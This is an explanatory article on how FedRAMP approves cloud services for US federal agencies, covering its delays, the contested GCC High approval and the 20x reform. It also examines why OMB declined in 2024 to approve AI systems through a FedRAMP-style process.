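# FedRAMP cloud authorization as a model for approving AI systems for federal use

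## How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government programme that sets and reviews security assessments of the cloud services federal agencies use. It lets agencies share one assessment of a service instead of each commissioning its own. A cloud service is computing that a company runs on its own machines and sells over the internet, from basic storage to complete products such as email. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has run FedRAMP since its creation in 2011. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes management rules for agencies, decides FedRAMP's scope and policy.

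In 2023, while OMB was drafting rules for how agencies use artificial intelligence, several commenters asked it to approve AI systems the way FedRAMP approves cloud services. OMB declined in March 2024. How good the proposal was depends partly on what a FedRAMP approval establishes. Many people inside and outside government have assumed it establishes more than it does.

### The duplication problem

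The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which Congress revised in 2014, makes each agency responsible for the security of its own information systems. OMB's Circular A-130, a standing policy on federal information, requires a senior official to authorize each system and explicitly accept the risk of running it. This decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO).

The arrangement suits a system that one agency builds and houses, but it works much less well for a commercial service with twenty agency customers, because twenty security offices then examine the same data centres, software and staff procedures. Federal Chief Information Officer VanRoekel (2011) founded FedRAMP in an OMB memo of 8 December, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*. He promised to reduce this duplication and the inconsistency and cost that came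 with it. The memo provided for common security requirements, accredited private firms to test providers against them, a board of three chief information officers to review the test results, and a repository where any agency could read those results. Agencies had to use FedRAMP whenever they authorized a cloud service.

The slogan was "do once, use many times", which appears in the first line of the benefits in CircleID's *White House Issues Cloud Computing Policy Standards* (2011). FedRAMP (2025) still uses a shorter form in its manual for agencies, the *Agency Authorization Playbook*. But VanRoekel's memo left FISMA unchanged and preserved every existing agency duty. Agencies could share an assessment, but each still had to sign its own authorization and take the blame if things went wrong.

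### The traditional route

FedRAMP calls its traditional route Rev5, after the fifth revision of the catalogue it takes its security requirements from. For example, a parks agency might want to buy a company's email service that no other agency has approved. The parks agency would then become what FedRAMP calls the initial agency partner, or sponsor.

The agency first assesses its own data using FIPS 199, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It judges how much harm would follow if outsiders read the information (a loss of confidentiality), altered it (integrity) or made it unavailable (availability). This determines whether the impact level is low, moderate or high. The parks agency's staff settle on moderate because its mail includes personnel disputes and contract negotiations.

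The level determines how many security controls the provider must have in place. A control is a required safeguard from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, such as encrypting stored data or logging who signs in. The counts below come from FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023). The last column gives the labels that replaced the levels in 2026, using the mapping in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

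| Impact level | Harm from a breach | Controls | Class since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 156 | B |
| Moderate | Serious | 323 | C |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 410 | D |

Class A is a new, transitional class for providers that intend to move to a higher one. FedRAMP bases these lists of controls on NIST's. At the low level, for example, it adds seven controls to NIST's 149. Under a lighter version of the low list, assessors test 66 controls and the provider attests to the other 90. FedRAMP left out most of NIST's privacy controls, reasoning that the right ones depend on the data an agency puts into the service. Agencies have to add those themselves.

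Next, the provider writes a system security plan. For the email service, the plan explains how the company meets each of the 323 controls. It also defines the boundary, the set of components that the approval will cover, and shows how federal data move through those components, which outside services they depend on, and where encryption protects the data. FedRAMP recommends that the agency read the plan before testing begins, because an error found later can require repeating the tests.

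A third-party assessor (3PAO), which is an accredited private firm, tests the service. The provider hires and pays the assessor, so the assessor has an incentive to please the provider while applying the standard. The assessor writes a test plan, checks that the controls work as the provider describes, validates the provider's scans for known software flaws, and carries out a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break in. It then reports its findings and recommends for or against approval. The provider responds with a plan of action and milestones, which lists the remaining weaknesses and the dates by which it will fix them.

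The parks agency receives a package containing the security plan, test plan, assessment report and list of remaining weaknesses. Its reviewers meet the provider and the assessor to go through the results and follow up on inconsistencies, such as a boundary diagram that does not match the text. They can send the assessor back to test something it missed, such as, in FedRAMP's example, whether federal data were encrypted. Some risks will remain, such as a component that the service cannot run without but that sits outside the tested boundary, and the agency has to decide whether to accept them. If it does, its authorizing official signs the ATO.

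FedRAMP reviews the package only after that. To judge whether other agencies could rely on the documents, its staff check that they are complete and list the known weaknesses correctly and consistently. They review packages in order of arrival. The playbook describes the review as "cursory", though the team can ask for clarification or technical fixes before it recommends approval. On this route, FedRAMP's reviewers work from documents, and the assessor has already carried out the hands-on testing. Once FedRAMP's leadership agrees, the email service appears as authorized on the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public database of cloud services. The label there has been "certified" since May 2026, according to the change log in FedRAMP (2026).

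### A second agency wants the same service

A year later, a benefits agency finds the email service on the Marketplace. FedRAMP's *Reusing Authorizations for Cloud Products Quick Guide* lists four steps for the agency: obtain the package, review it, issue its own ATO, and monitor the service. The agency signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets access to the documents for 60 days, with extensions on request.

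An agency that reuses an existing FedRAMP package may skip most of the work. Nobody writes a second security plan, hires a second assessor or tests the 323 controls again. FedRAMP discourages agencies from redoing this work. Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, an agency may not ask a certified provider for additional material unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may still ask ordinary questions about the package without taking these steps.

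The benefits agency still has to make several decisions that the package doesn't settle. It must judge whether moderate is the right level for its own mail, which contains claimants' medical details. It must also configure the service by setting who gets an account, how they sign in, and what the logs record. Every package lists the controls that the customer is responsible for, and the parks agency's settings protect only the parks agency. If the benefits agency connects the email service to its claims database, it creates a new risk that no assessor has examined. It must also meet its own privacy and record-keeping duties.

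Agencies can also reach different decisions about the same remaining weaknesses, because they have different things to lose. Suppose the assessor found that staff in one of the provider's support offices can reset a customer's password without a second person's approval, and the provider has promised a fix within six months. The parks agency accepted that. The benefits agency, reading the same report, may reasonably refuse, wait for the fix, or let only some of its offices use the service in the meantime.

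If the official signs, the agency sends a copy of the ATO letter to FedRAMP and gains permanent access to the package. It needs that access for continuous monitoring, the last stage of the process and the only one that doesn't end. On the traditional route, the provider updates its list of weaknesses every month and undergoes an assessment every year. Each agency customer must review the updates and assessments and approve significant changes to the service. Once the provider has two agency customers, it must run a joint process so they can do this together, typically at a monthly meeting.

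The benefits agency must still monitor the service itself, even though the parks agency approved it first. FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* says that agencies should not expect FedRAMP or each other to monitor their systems for them, and that an agency that does not monitor must accept the risk of not doing so. It also notes that inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, commonly fault agencies for failing to monitor their cloud services properly.

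### From the Joint Authorization Board to the 2022 Act

For most of FedRAMP's history, a provider could also get in without a sponsor, through the Joint Authorization Board. The board consisted of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. It set the control lists and the accreditation criteria for assessors, and it reviewed some services itself. FedRAMP told providers that the board favoured services it thought most likely to spread across government. A service that passed received a provisional authorization, which VanRoekel had described as an initial approval that agencies could build on when granting their own ATOs. It was provisional because the board could not accept risk on an agency's behalf.

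OMB replaced this body in May 2024 with a seven-member FedRAMP Board. *OMB Establishes FedRAMP Board* (Edwards, 2024) lists members from the three original organizations and from the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Air Force, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The new board sets requirements and does not regularly take part in approving individual services.

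FedRAMP rested on VanRoekel's memo for eleven years, until the FedRAMP Authorization Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act introduced a "presumption of adequacy". Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, an agency must presume that the security assessment and other materials in a FedRAMP package are adequate for use in its own ATO. The presumption covers only those materials, not the conclusion that the agency should run the service.

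Under the Act, the presumption doesn't change an agency's FISMA duties or prevent its head from finding a demonstrable need for security requirements beyond FedRAMP's. An agency can also find the package "wholly or substantially deficient", but must put its reasons in writing. Before starting a new FedRAMP authorization, it must check whether one already exists and, as far as practicable, reuse the work. These provisions don't oblige any official to sign an authorization, but in effect they require an agency to justify repeating or extending an assessment, which before 2022 it could more easily do out of habit.

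OMB put the Act into practice on 25 July 2024 with memo M-24-15, which also rescinded the 2011 memo. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young 2024), as the new memo is titled, contains the OMB director's instructions to all agencies. It reports that agencies had reused the authorizations of more than 300 cloud offerings hundreds of times, and it calls for a Marketplace of many thousands of offerings. The presumption applies only at or below the approved impact level, and only while the provider keeps up its monitoring duties. If the benefits agency had rated its mail as high impact, the email service's moderate approval would not have been enough, but the agency could have done the additional work and authorized the service at the higher level itself.

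M-24-15 also revived approval without a sponsor, in a different form. FedRAMP's director can now sign a "program authorization" for a service that several agencies are likely to want. The director decides what risk is acceptable for a service that carries FedRAMP's name, and each agency's authorizing official decides what is acceptable for that agency. Young added that a FedRAMP authorization is not an endorsement of the product.

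### Two decisions with one name

Part of the confusion came from the word "authorization", which both FedRAMP and the agencies used for what they issued. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* concedes that far too many people took FedRAMP's version for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government. Its rules for 2026 therefore use "FedRAMP certification" for that version and keep "authorization to operate" for the agency's decision. FedRAMP changed from impact levels to lettered classes for a similar reason. An impact level describes an agency's system and the information in it, and FedRAMP no longer wants providers and agencies to read it as a property of the product.

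In the 2025 playbook, an official issues an ATO for the cloud service. FedRAMP's current guidance tells agencies never to do that. It says they should authorize the federal information system that uses the service, with its particular data, settings and connections, and treat the service as an external resource. The benefits agency would authorize "our correspondence system, which runs on this company's email", and its paperwork would cover what the agency itself configures and operates. This seems to describe more accurately what the agency's official was already deciding.

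FedRAMP is closing the traditional route and will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, though existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028. It is moving providers to FedRAMP 20x, a faster route that relies on automated evidence. It also intends to grant all initial certifications itself, which would end the sponsor's role, and it already advises agencies to direct providers toward this approach. None of these changes removes the agency's own ATO. FedRAMP's copy of the Act includes a sunset clause that repeals it five years after enactment, on 23 December 2027. Unless Congress renews the Act, the presumption of adequacy will lose its legal basis on that date.

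## How well FedRAMP has worked: delays, costs, weak scrutiny and the 20x reform

VanRoekel's 2011 memo aimed for FedRAMP to save agencies time and money by having them share security assessments, and to make those assessments reliable enough to share. Agencies now share them on a large scale. But for most of the programme's life, approval took so long and cost so much that most companies never sought it. In at least one important case, FedRAMP also approved a service whose security its own reviewers could not establish. The two problems are connected, because closer review takes longer and FedRAMP is a small office.

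### Reuse, costs and the shortage of sponsors

The number of authorizations that 24 major agencies issued through FedRAMP rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, according to the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), and to 1,478 in April 2023, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). FedRAMP had approved 300 services by then, so each had about five authorizations on average, including the sponsor's own where there was one. Use was uneven, with six agencies having at least 100 authorizations each and 13 having fewer than 50.

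Nobody knows how much money this saved. GAO asked six agencies and 13 providers what they had spent on approvals between 2020 and 2022, but few had tracked their costs, so it got estimates. Agencies mostly put the cost of sponsoring one service between $69,000 and $400,000, with a low of about $12,000 and a high of $706,000. Eight providers reported between $300,000 and $3.7 million, but they counted different things. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. GAO warned that its sample did not represent agencies or providers in general. The agencies' figures also cover only sponsoring a service, so they don't show what an agency spends when it reuses an existing approval. GAO closed its recommendation on cost tracking after OMB's 2024 memo told agencies to report these costs.

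The sponsor pays for the first review, and later agencies get much of the benefit. Five of the six agencies told GAO that they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service. Four providers said it was hard to find a sponsor, even among agencies that wanted the product. FedRAMP (2025), a review of the programme's own record, quotes an industry group as saying that several agencies sponsor nothing and rely on other departments' work. In FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government’s AI age?*, a trade association official said that finding a willing agency could take months or even years. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said in March 2025 that the programme was "so expensive and burdensome right now that most companies never consider it".

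Many agencies also used cloud services that FedRAMP had not approved, although OMB required them to use the programme. In GAO's 2019 survey, 15 of the 24 agencies reported doing this. One reported 90 such services, and the other 14 reported a total of 157. By late 2022 the number of agencies had fallen to nine, including GSA itself. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that some of their unapproved services met special needs and that others were older than FedRAMP. GAO partly blamed OMB, which had not properly monitored whether agencies complied.

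### How FedRAMP cleared its backlog

By autumn 2024, FedRAMP's final approval was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Close to 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 in the following year. It had approved a little more than 350 in 13 years. A company starting from scratch could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor. The Joint Authorization Board, which had offered a route that didn't require a sponsor, had shut down before OMB and GSA had a replacement ready.

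Products also faced delays after approval. Providers needed permission to make significant changes, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that getting it took 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP's requirements also pushed companies to build separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP now concedes were less effective and more expensive than the commercial versions.

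FedRAMP cleared its backlog in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). It approved 131 services by the traditional route that year. A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that it had approved 49 the year before. By July 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported that fewer than 15 services were in the queue and that a review typically took under five weeks. By September, reviews typically took less than 30 days.

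FedRAMP achieved this partly by putting nearly all its staff on the backlog from December 2024. With the FedRAMP Board's agreement, reviewers also stopped trying to eliminate all risk in the final review and concentrated on whether agencies had the information they needed to judge it. The 30-day figure therefore describes a narrower review than the one that used to take a year. It also covers only the last stage, which starts when FedRAMP receives the finished package.

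### What reviewers could not establish about GCC High

Signs of weak scrutiny appeared well before the backlog peaked. In 2019 GAO looked at security packages in four agencies and found that some assessment reports at GSA, the Environmental Protection Agency and parts of the health department did not summarize whether the controls had worked when assessors tested them. In *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, an investigation for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, Dudley and Burke (2026) report that FedRAMP had approved many thin packages of this kind. A former reviewer told them that FedRAMP then began to examine new packages more closely.

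Microsoft's GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data, reached FedRAMP in April 2020. The Justice Department had sponsored and authorized it, and soon put it into use across the department. Justice and an accredited assessor had both reviewed it against FedRAMP's standards, so FedRAMP should have had little left to do.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show how information moves between servers and where it is encrypted. Microsoft replied that drawing these for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that didn't show where data is encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers provided a template, but Microsoft's diagrams never had the detail they wanted, and the effort never got beyond Exchange. Former FedRAMP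 staff said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such material. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams, so that "there was always something missing". Microsoft says it found other ways to share the information.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. That summer, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had broken into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government service that FedRAMP had approved. Conrad understood from a call with the White House that it would support him in standing firm. At a meeting in December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept what the Justice Department and the assessor had found. Melinda Rogers, the Justice official who had authorized GCC High, backed him. Their position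 had some logic, since FedRAMP accredits the assessors and can raise any doubts about an assessor's work with the assessor.

But the assessors seem to have had doubts too. Microsoft had hired two firms in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. A former reviewer says that in 2020 both told FedRAMP privately that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because it knew that a firm might hesitate to put bad news about a paying client in an official report. Kratos says that it would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. But FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation.

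GSA maintains that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should report problems as formal findings. It did not answer questions about the private channel. If FedRAMP needed such a channel, it evidently did not expect the formal reports to contain everything the assessors knew. Providers can also choose among assessors. One told GAO that it had trouble finding an assessor that suited its priorities and budget. Though normal for choosing a supplier, these criteria are awkward for choosing an examiner.

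Waterman became director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team, which put aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. The team got through two of GCC High's many services (Exchange Online and Teams) and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. The team recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

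FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The team gave the reason in its summary: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report that described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. Microsoft says that it never received the team's findings and that it has met the conditions.

Dudley and Burke worked from internal documents, meeting minutes and interviews. Many of the interviews were with anonymous officials, but Conrad and Eric Mill, then GSA's head of cloud strategy, spoke on the record. The evidence concerns one unusually large and complicated product, GCC High, and doesn't establish how secure it is. FedRAMP's reviewers didn't know either when they had to decide whether to authorize it.

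The order of steps on the traditional route makes this kind of outcome more likely. An agency authorizes and deploys a service before FedRAMP has reviewed it, while the Marketplace lists the service as "in process". Other agencies took the Justice Department's authorization as a sign that GCC High met federal standards, and defence contractors bought it too. While FedRAMP held out for an answer, each new customer made a refusal more disruptive, so FedRAMP became less able to refuse even if the answer was bad.

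The package also did not disclose that Microsoft was using engineers based in China to service government cloud systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department barred foreigners from maintaining its systems without a waiver. A department employee said officials there learned of the practice from ProPublica in 2025. Microsoft acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told officials about them before 2020. The company has since ended the practice.

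### The 20x route

FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, aims first to reduce paperwork. A provider reports against Key Security Indicators, which are measurable security outcomes, instead of describing each control in writing. It supports these reports with automated evidence as far as possible. For example, a provider that might once have written a paragraph about its encryption policy would now run a recurring check on the live system and show the results.

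Other new rules cover what happens after approval. Providers can publish their evidence through their own online portals, where agencies can get it directly. They must look for weaknesses more often and more thoroughly, and fix the dangerous ones within set periods. They can also make significant changes without waiting for permission, as long as they notify their customers. FedRAMP is extending several of these rules to services approved through the traditional route.

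FedRAMP first tested the approach in a pilot at the low level, which produced 13 approvals from 27 submissions by the end of September 2025. At the moderate level, it received 14 qualifying submissions, granted the first approvals on 6 March 2026 and added six more by late April (FedRAMP, 2026). The Consolidated Rules for 2026 followed on 24 June and turned the pilots into a regular route that requires no sponsor.

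FedRAMP's certification classes reflect how much documentation and continuing reporting a provider owes. A Class C certification gives an agency more evidence than a Class B one, but it doesn't mean the product is safer. Class A, which requires the least, grew out of a proposal that Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes as a temporary, quick path for services that have already passed an outside assessment. The first assessment FedRAMP accepted is SOC 2 Type II, a common commercial audit of how well a company's controls worked over several months.

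The figures below, for early November 2026, come from Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

| Class | Full 20x certifications | Pilot 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A (entry level) | 7 | None |
| B (formerly low) | None | 12 |
| C (formerly moderate) | 1 | About 14 |
| D (formerly high) | None | None |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process. Eight full certifications in almost 20 months is still a slow start for a programme that aims to certify thousands, and the traditional route produced 131 approvals in fiscal 2025 alone. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely, but admits it lacks the data to show this on the Marketplace. It also stopped showing reuse figures publicly in July, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026), so outsiders now have less evidence for checking whether agencies use each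 assessment many times.

All this happened while FedRAMP was shrinking. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes it as an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. According to its public roadmap, FedRAMP had 80 staff, including contractors, in January 2025, 20 in July and 28 at the end of September. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was about $10 million, nearly all of it for staff, and it hoped to grow to 43 people. It called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk. FedRAMP approved more services with far fewer people, which suggests that much of the old process was wasteful. It may also mean that reviewers now look less closely, and the approval counts are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

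### Whether 20x fixes the scrutiny

20x addresses delay much better than it addresses weak scrutiny, though it would probably have helped with part of the GCC High case. The second review team found problems with Microsoft's vulnerability scanning and repairs, and 20x requires frequent evidence about both. It is also harder to mislead assessors with repeated checks of a live system than with a written description or a staged demonstration. Federal prosecutors have charged a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture with hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors and telling others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.

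Dropping the sponsor requirement should help too. If FedRAMP reviews a service before any agency depends on it, refusing it won't disrupt any agency's work. This helps less with the pilot-certified products, because agencies have already adopted them. If one of them didn't meet the full rules, FedRAMP would face a smaller version of the choice it faced in December 2024.

The main problem with GCC High, however, was the more basic one that reviewers did not know where the data went. An automated check covers only the components that the provider has connected to it, so someone still has to ask whether any are missing and keep asking until the provider answers. FedRAMP spent 480 hours asking about GCC High, without success. With a few dozen staff and a target of 30 days per package, it could not make the same effort often.

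The assessors' incentives also remain. FedRAMP's rules for the first 20x pilot still required packages to name a third-party assessor, and companies also commission and pay for the commercial audits behind Class A. In December 2025 FedRAMP (2025) announced that it would act as the assessor for the first time, for three AI services. The assessor would then no longer be paid by the company it assesses, but this approach needs skilled staff, which FedRAMP has been short of.

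GSA told Dudley and Burke that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. The 2024 OMB memo had called for an expert programme that could validate providers' security claims. Mill, who co-wrote the memo, says that after a breach the public will not expect to hear that FedRAMP is "just a paper-pusher". Each agency has always signed its own ATO, which supports GSA's position, but the 2022 Act also tells agencies to presume that a FedRAMP package is adequate. If FedRAMP mainly checks that the information is there, that presumption depends heavily on an assessor whom the provider paid.

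Agencies are not well placed to compensate for this. Waterman told the FedRAMP Board in December 2025 that most agencies had not updated their security policies as the law required, and blamed FedRAMP for not giving them a clear starting point. In a separate review of cloud security, GAO made 12 recommendations to the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration because they had not fully implemented key practices for the systems it examined.

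## Proposals to approve AI the FedRAMP way, and why OMB declined

OMB published its draft memo on agencies' use of AI on 1 November 2023. It received 208 submissions by the 5 December deadline and replied to them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024).

The draft required agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for each use of AI that affects people's safety or rights, or stop using the AI. An agency had to assess the likely impact, test the system in the conditions where staff would use it, have it evaluated by people who had not developed it, and keep monitoring it. The agency also had to notify people whom the AI had affected badly and, where practicable, let them choose a human decision instead. The agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a practice.

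Each agency had to do all this for itself. If ten agencies bought the same product, its vendor could expect ten sets of questions about its training data and error rates. Many commenters therefore asked for a "do once, use many" approach, such as a standard form that a vendor would fill in once and any agency would accept. Some went further and asked OMB to put AI through FedRAMP.

### What Hammond and stackArmor proposed

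Samuel Hammond (2023), senior economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, made the simplest proposal in his comment *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of AI*. He asked the government to evaluate the most common AI services once and authorize them for every agency, so that the agencies' own AI officers and boards could concentrate on "bespoke or ad hoc" systems. FedRAMP would build NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into its approval process, alongside the SP 800-53 security controls it already used. Hammond thought it "only logical" to use the cloud programme, since agencies would get most AI through the cloud anyway. He also expected the line between AI and ordinary software to blur, in which case a separate approval process for AI would gradually cover most of what agencies buy.

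The comparison between the two NIST documents is weak. An assessor can check whether a provider has an SP 800-53 control in place, but the AI framework describes how an organization should find, measure and manage risks, and it sets no pass marks. FedRAMP would have had to write its own test before it could assess a chatbot against the framework. Hammond's position also contains some tension. He worried that agency boards would police "phantom risks, like bias or discrimination", but managing harmful bias is one of the framework's stated aims, so his plan would have brought bias into every review.

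The contractor stackArmor, which sells help with federal security approvals, made a more detailed proposal in its comment of 4 December 2023, *Accelerating Safe and Secure AI Adoption with ATO for AI*. It proposed keeping the existing security ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability and adding ratings for safety, bias and explainability (how well people can understand why the system produced a given output). The six ratings would determine which controls a system needed. Most controls would come from SP 800-53, and an "overlay" would add the AI controls that SP 800-53 lacked. NIST, GSA and the defence and homeland security departments would write this up as a standard profile that agencies could cite in contracts.

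stackArmor also suggested FedRAMP's third-party assessors as a "starting point" for the independent review that the draft memo called for. It warned that "snowflake" rules, different at every agency, would deter small vendors. The company had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the advisers it quoted in support included a former FedRAMP director. But it also had a precedent. Agencies secured their first cloud systems with the existing control catalogue plus an overlay, and NIST wrote cloud security into the catalogue's next revision.

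It is less clear whether that precedent applies to bias. A high bias rating means that biased output would do serious harm, but an assessor would still need to know which groups to compare, which errors to count, and how large a gap between groups counts as a failure. Security assessors had little reason to know this in 2023, so the profile would have had to supply it.

### OMB's summarizer example

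OMB declined the proposals on 28 March 2024, the day it issued the final memo, M-24-10. It explained that FedRAMP deals with security controls that apply broadly, whereas the memo dealt mainly with how an agency uses AI and how that use affects people. OMB therefore concluded that FedRAMP was "not a suitable vehicle" for checking whether agencies had followed the memo's practices.

OMB gave the example of a system that summarizes text. One agency might use it on news articles and another to review applications for veterans' benefits. OMB said the impact assessment and real-world testing would differ significantly for the two uses.

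Suppose the summarizer leaves an important fact out of one document in a hundred. A press office that runs 1,000 articles through it loses ten details, most of which somebody will read elsewhere. If a benefits office runs 1,000 applications through it, ten veterans' summaries will lack something important, perhaps the diagnosis that connects an illness to their service. The harm depends on whether the claims examiner also reads the full file and how easily the veteran can appeal. The error rate may also differ, because claims files contain scanned forms, handwriting and medical abbreviations, and a vendor learns little about how its product handles those by testing it on news articles. The benefits office has to run its own test, with its own files and staff.

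OMB was right that no single approval could cover both uses. It rejected risk tiers like the European Union's on similar grounds, because risk depends heavily on context.

The example is a weaker argument against stackArmor's scheme, in which each agency would rate its own use. The press office could rate the summarizer low on all six scales, while the benefits office could rate it high for bias and explainability and take on more controls. FedRAMP's security levels similarly depend on the agency's data. OMB did not discuss stackArmor's scheme in its reply, which addressed commenters who wanted a "centralized approving authority" for the memo's requirements. FedRAMP has never had such authority, even over security, because each agency signs its own ATO.

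### What agencies could still share

A more modest proposal would leave every decision about use with the agency and share only the evidence about the product. For the summarizer, that evidence might include how the vendor trained it, how its accuracy changes with document length, whether instructions hidden in a document can take control of it, and how often the vendor updates it. The answers are the same for the press office and the benefits office, so neither gains by investigating them separately.

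OMB came close to accepting this elsewhere in its reply. Some commenters wanted the memo's data requirements to cover only the data an agency adds itself, not the vendor's training data. OMB kept the training data within the requirements because research had shown that flaws in it significantly affect how an AI system later performs. Those flaws are part of the product wherever an agency uses it.

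OMB also made concessions on sharing. Under the final memo, it would work through a council of the agencies' Chief AI Officers to share templates, examples of key documents, user guides, lessons learned and technical information on testing. This gives agencies some of what a FedRAMP package contains. OMB's reply does not mention an accredited assessor to vouch for the material, or any requirement that agencies accept each other's findings. Without these, a cautious agency has good reason to repeat another's work.

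There are reasons to doubt that a fuller system would have saved much work. The minimum practices applied only to uses that affect rights or safety. Hammond's government-wide approval would have best suited uses such as drafting emails with a common chatbot, but agencies had few AI checks to duplicate for those. For a use such as reviewing benefit claims, most of the work is testing that each agency must do itself. Sharing would probably help most when several agencies use a product in much the same sensitive way, such as to match travellers' faces to their identity photographs. No one seems to have estimated how common such cases are.

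Shared evidence can also weaken the local check it is meant to support, as happened when other agencies relied on the Justice Department's authorization of GCC High. A benefits office with an impressive test report on a summarizer might be tempted to shorten its own test, especially with a deadline approaching. Commenters told OMB that the original compliance date for the practices, 1 August 2024, was too early, and OMB moved it only to 1 December.

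### Schoemaker's case for auditing by risk

Two months after OMB's refusal, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) examined who should check vendors' claims. Schoemaker, an Air Force major on a fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew mainly on the Defense Department's attempts to make its suppliers follow cybersecurity rules.

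The department at first let suppliers certify themselves. In 2019 auditors examined nine contractors and found that they lacked many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed to comply based on their own assessments, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. Those suppliers had written cybersecurity rules to follow. A vendor assessing its own AI for bias or safety would have vaguer rules and the same reasons to rate itself generously.

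Auditing every supplier, the obvious remedy, proved too expensive. The department planned to have outside firms audit more than 221,000 suppliers, then cut the number to about 78,000 after objections. It estimated that an audit and certification would cost a supplier about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. Even for the smaller group, the difference came to about $1.8 billion a year. Suppliers also objected to the auditors' power. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private firms would in effect decide who could bid for government contracts, which was the government's job.

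Schoemaker thought FedRAMP had avoided both problems. Its assessors examine individual products rather than a company's entire operations, so it needed far fewer audits, and the government kept the final decision. He recommended the same approach for AI, in which officials would sort systems by risk, require audits of individual products only for the riskier ones, and make the final decision themselves. He also wanted a government centre of expertise to oversee the auditors. NIST would first have to revise its AI framework or write a new standard so that auditors had mandatory requirements to check against.

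His view of FedRAMP's audits now looks too favorable, given what later emerged about GCC High and about assessors paid by the companies they assess. The example he used to argue that OMB's categories were too broad is also wrong. He complained that the memo applied the same practices to a sorting arm on an assembly line and the seeker on a missile, but OMB had excluded AI that is part of a national security system, which by law includes equipment integral to a weapon.

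The more serious difficulty is auditing by risk while also auditing single products. The summarizer is one product with a low-risk use and a high-risk one, so an auditor needs to know the use before deciding how thorough to be. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, favoured approving systems for defined operating conditions, which would avoid this problem. An approval might cover the summarizer for published English text, so long as nobody bases a decision about a person on the summary. The press office could rely on that approval, and the benefits office would know that it could not. But the conditions would be hard to write. Narrow conditions would fit few agencies, so there would be little reuse, and broad ones would bring back OMB's objection. Somebody would also have to notice when staff started using the summarizer for something else.

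### From the 2024 memos to GSA's contract clause

OMB followed M-24-10 with a second memo that autumn, M-24-18, on how agencies should buy AI. President Trump revoked the executive order behind both memos in January 2025, and OMB replaced them on 3 April.

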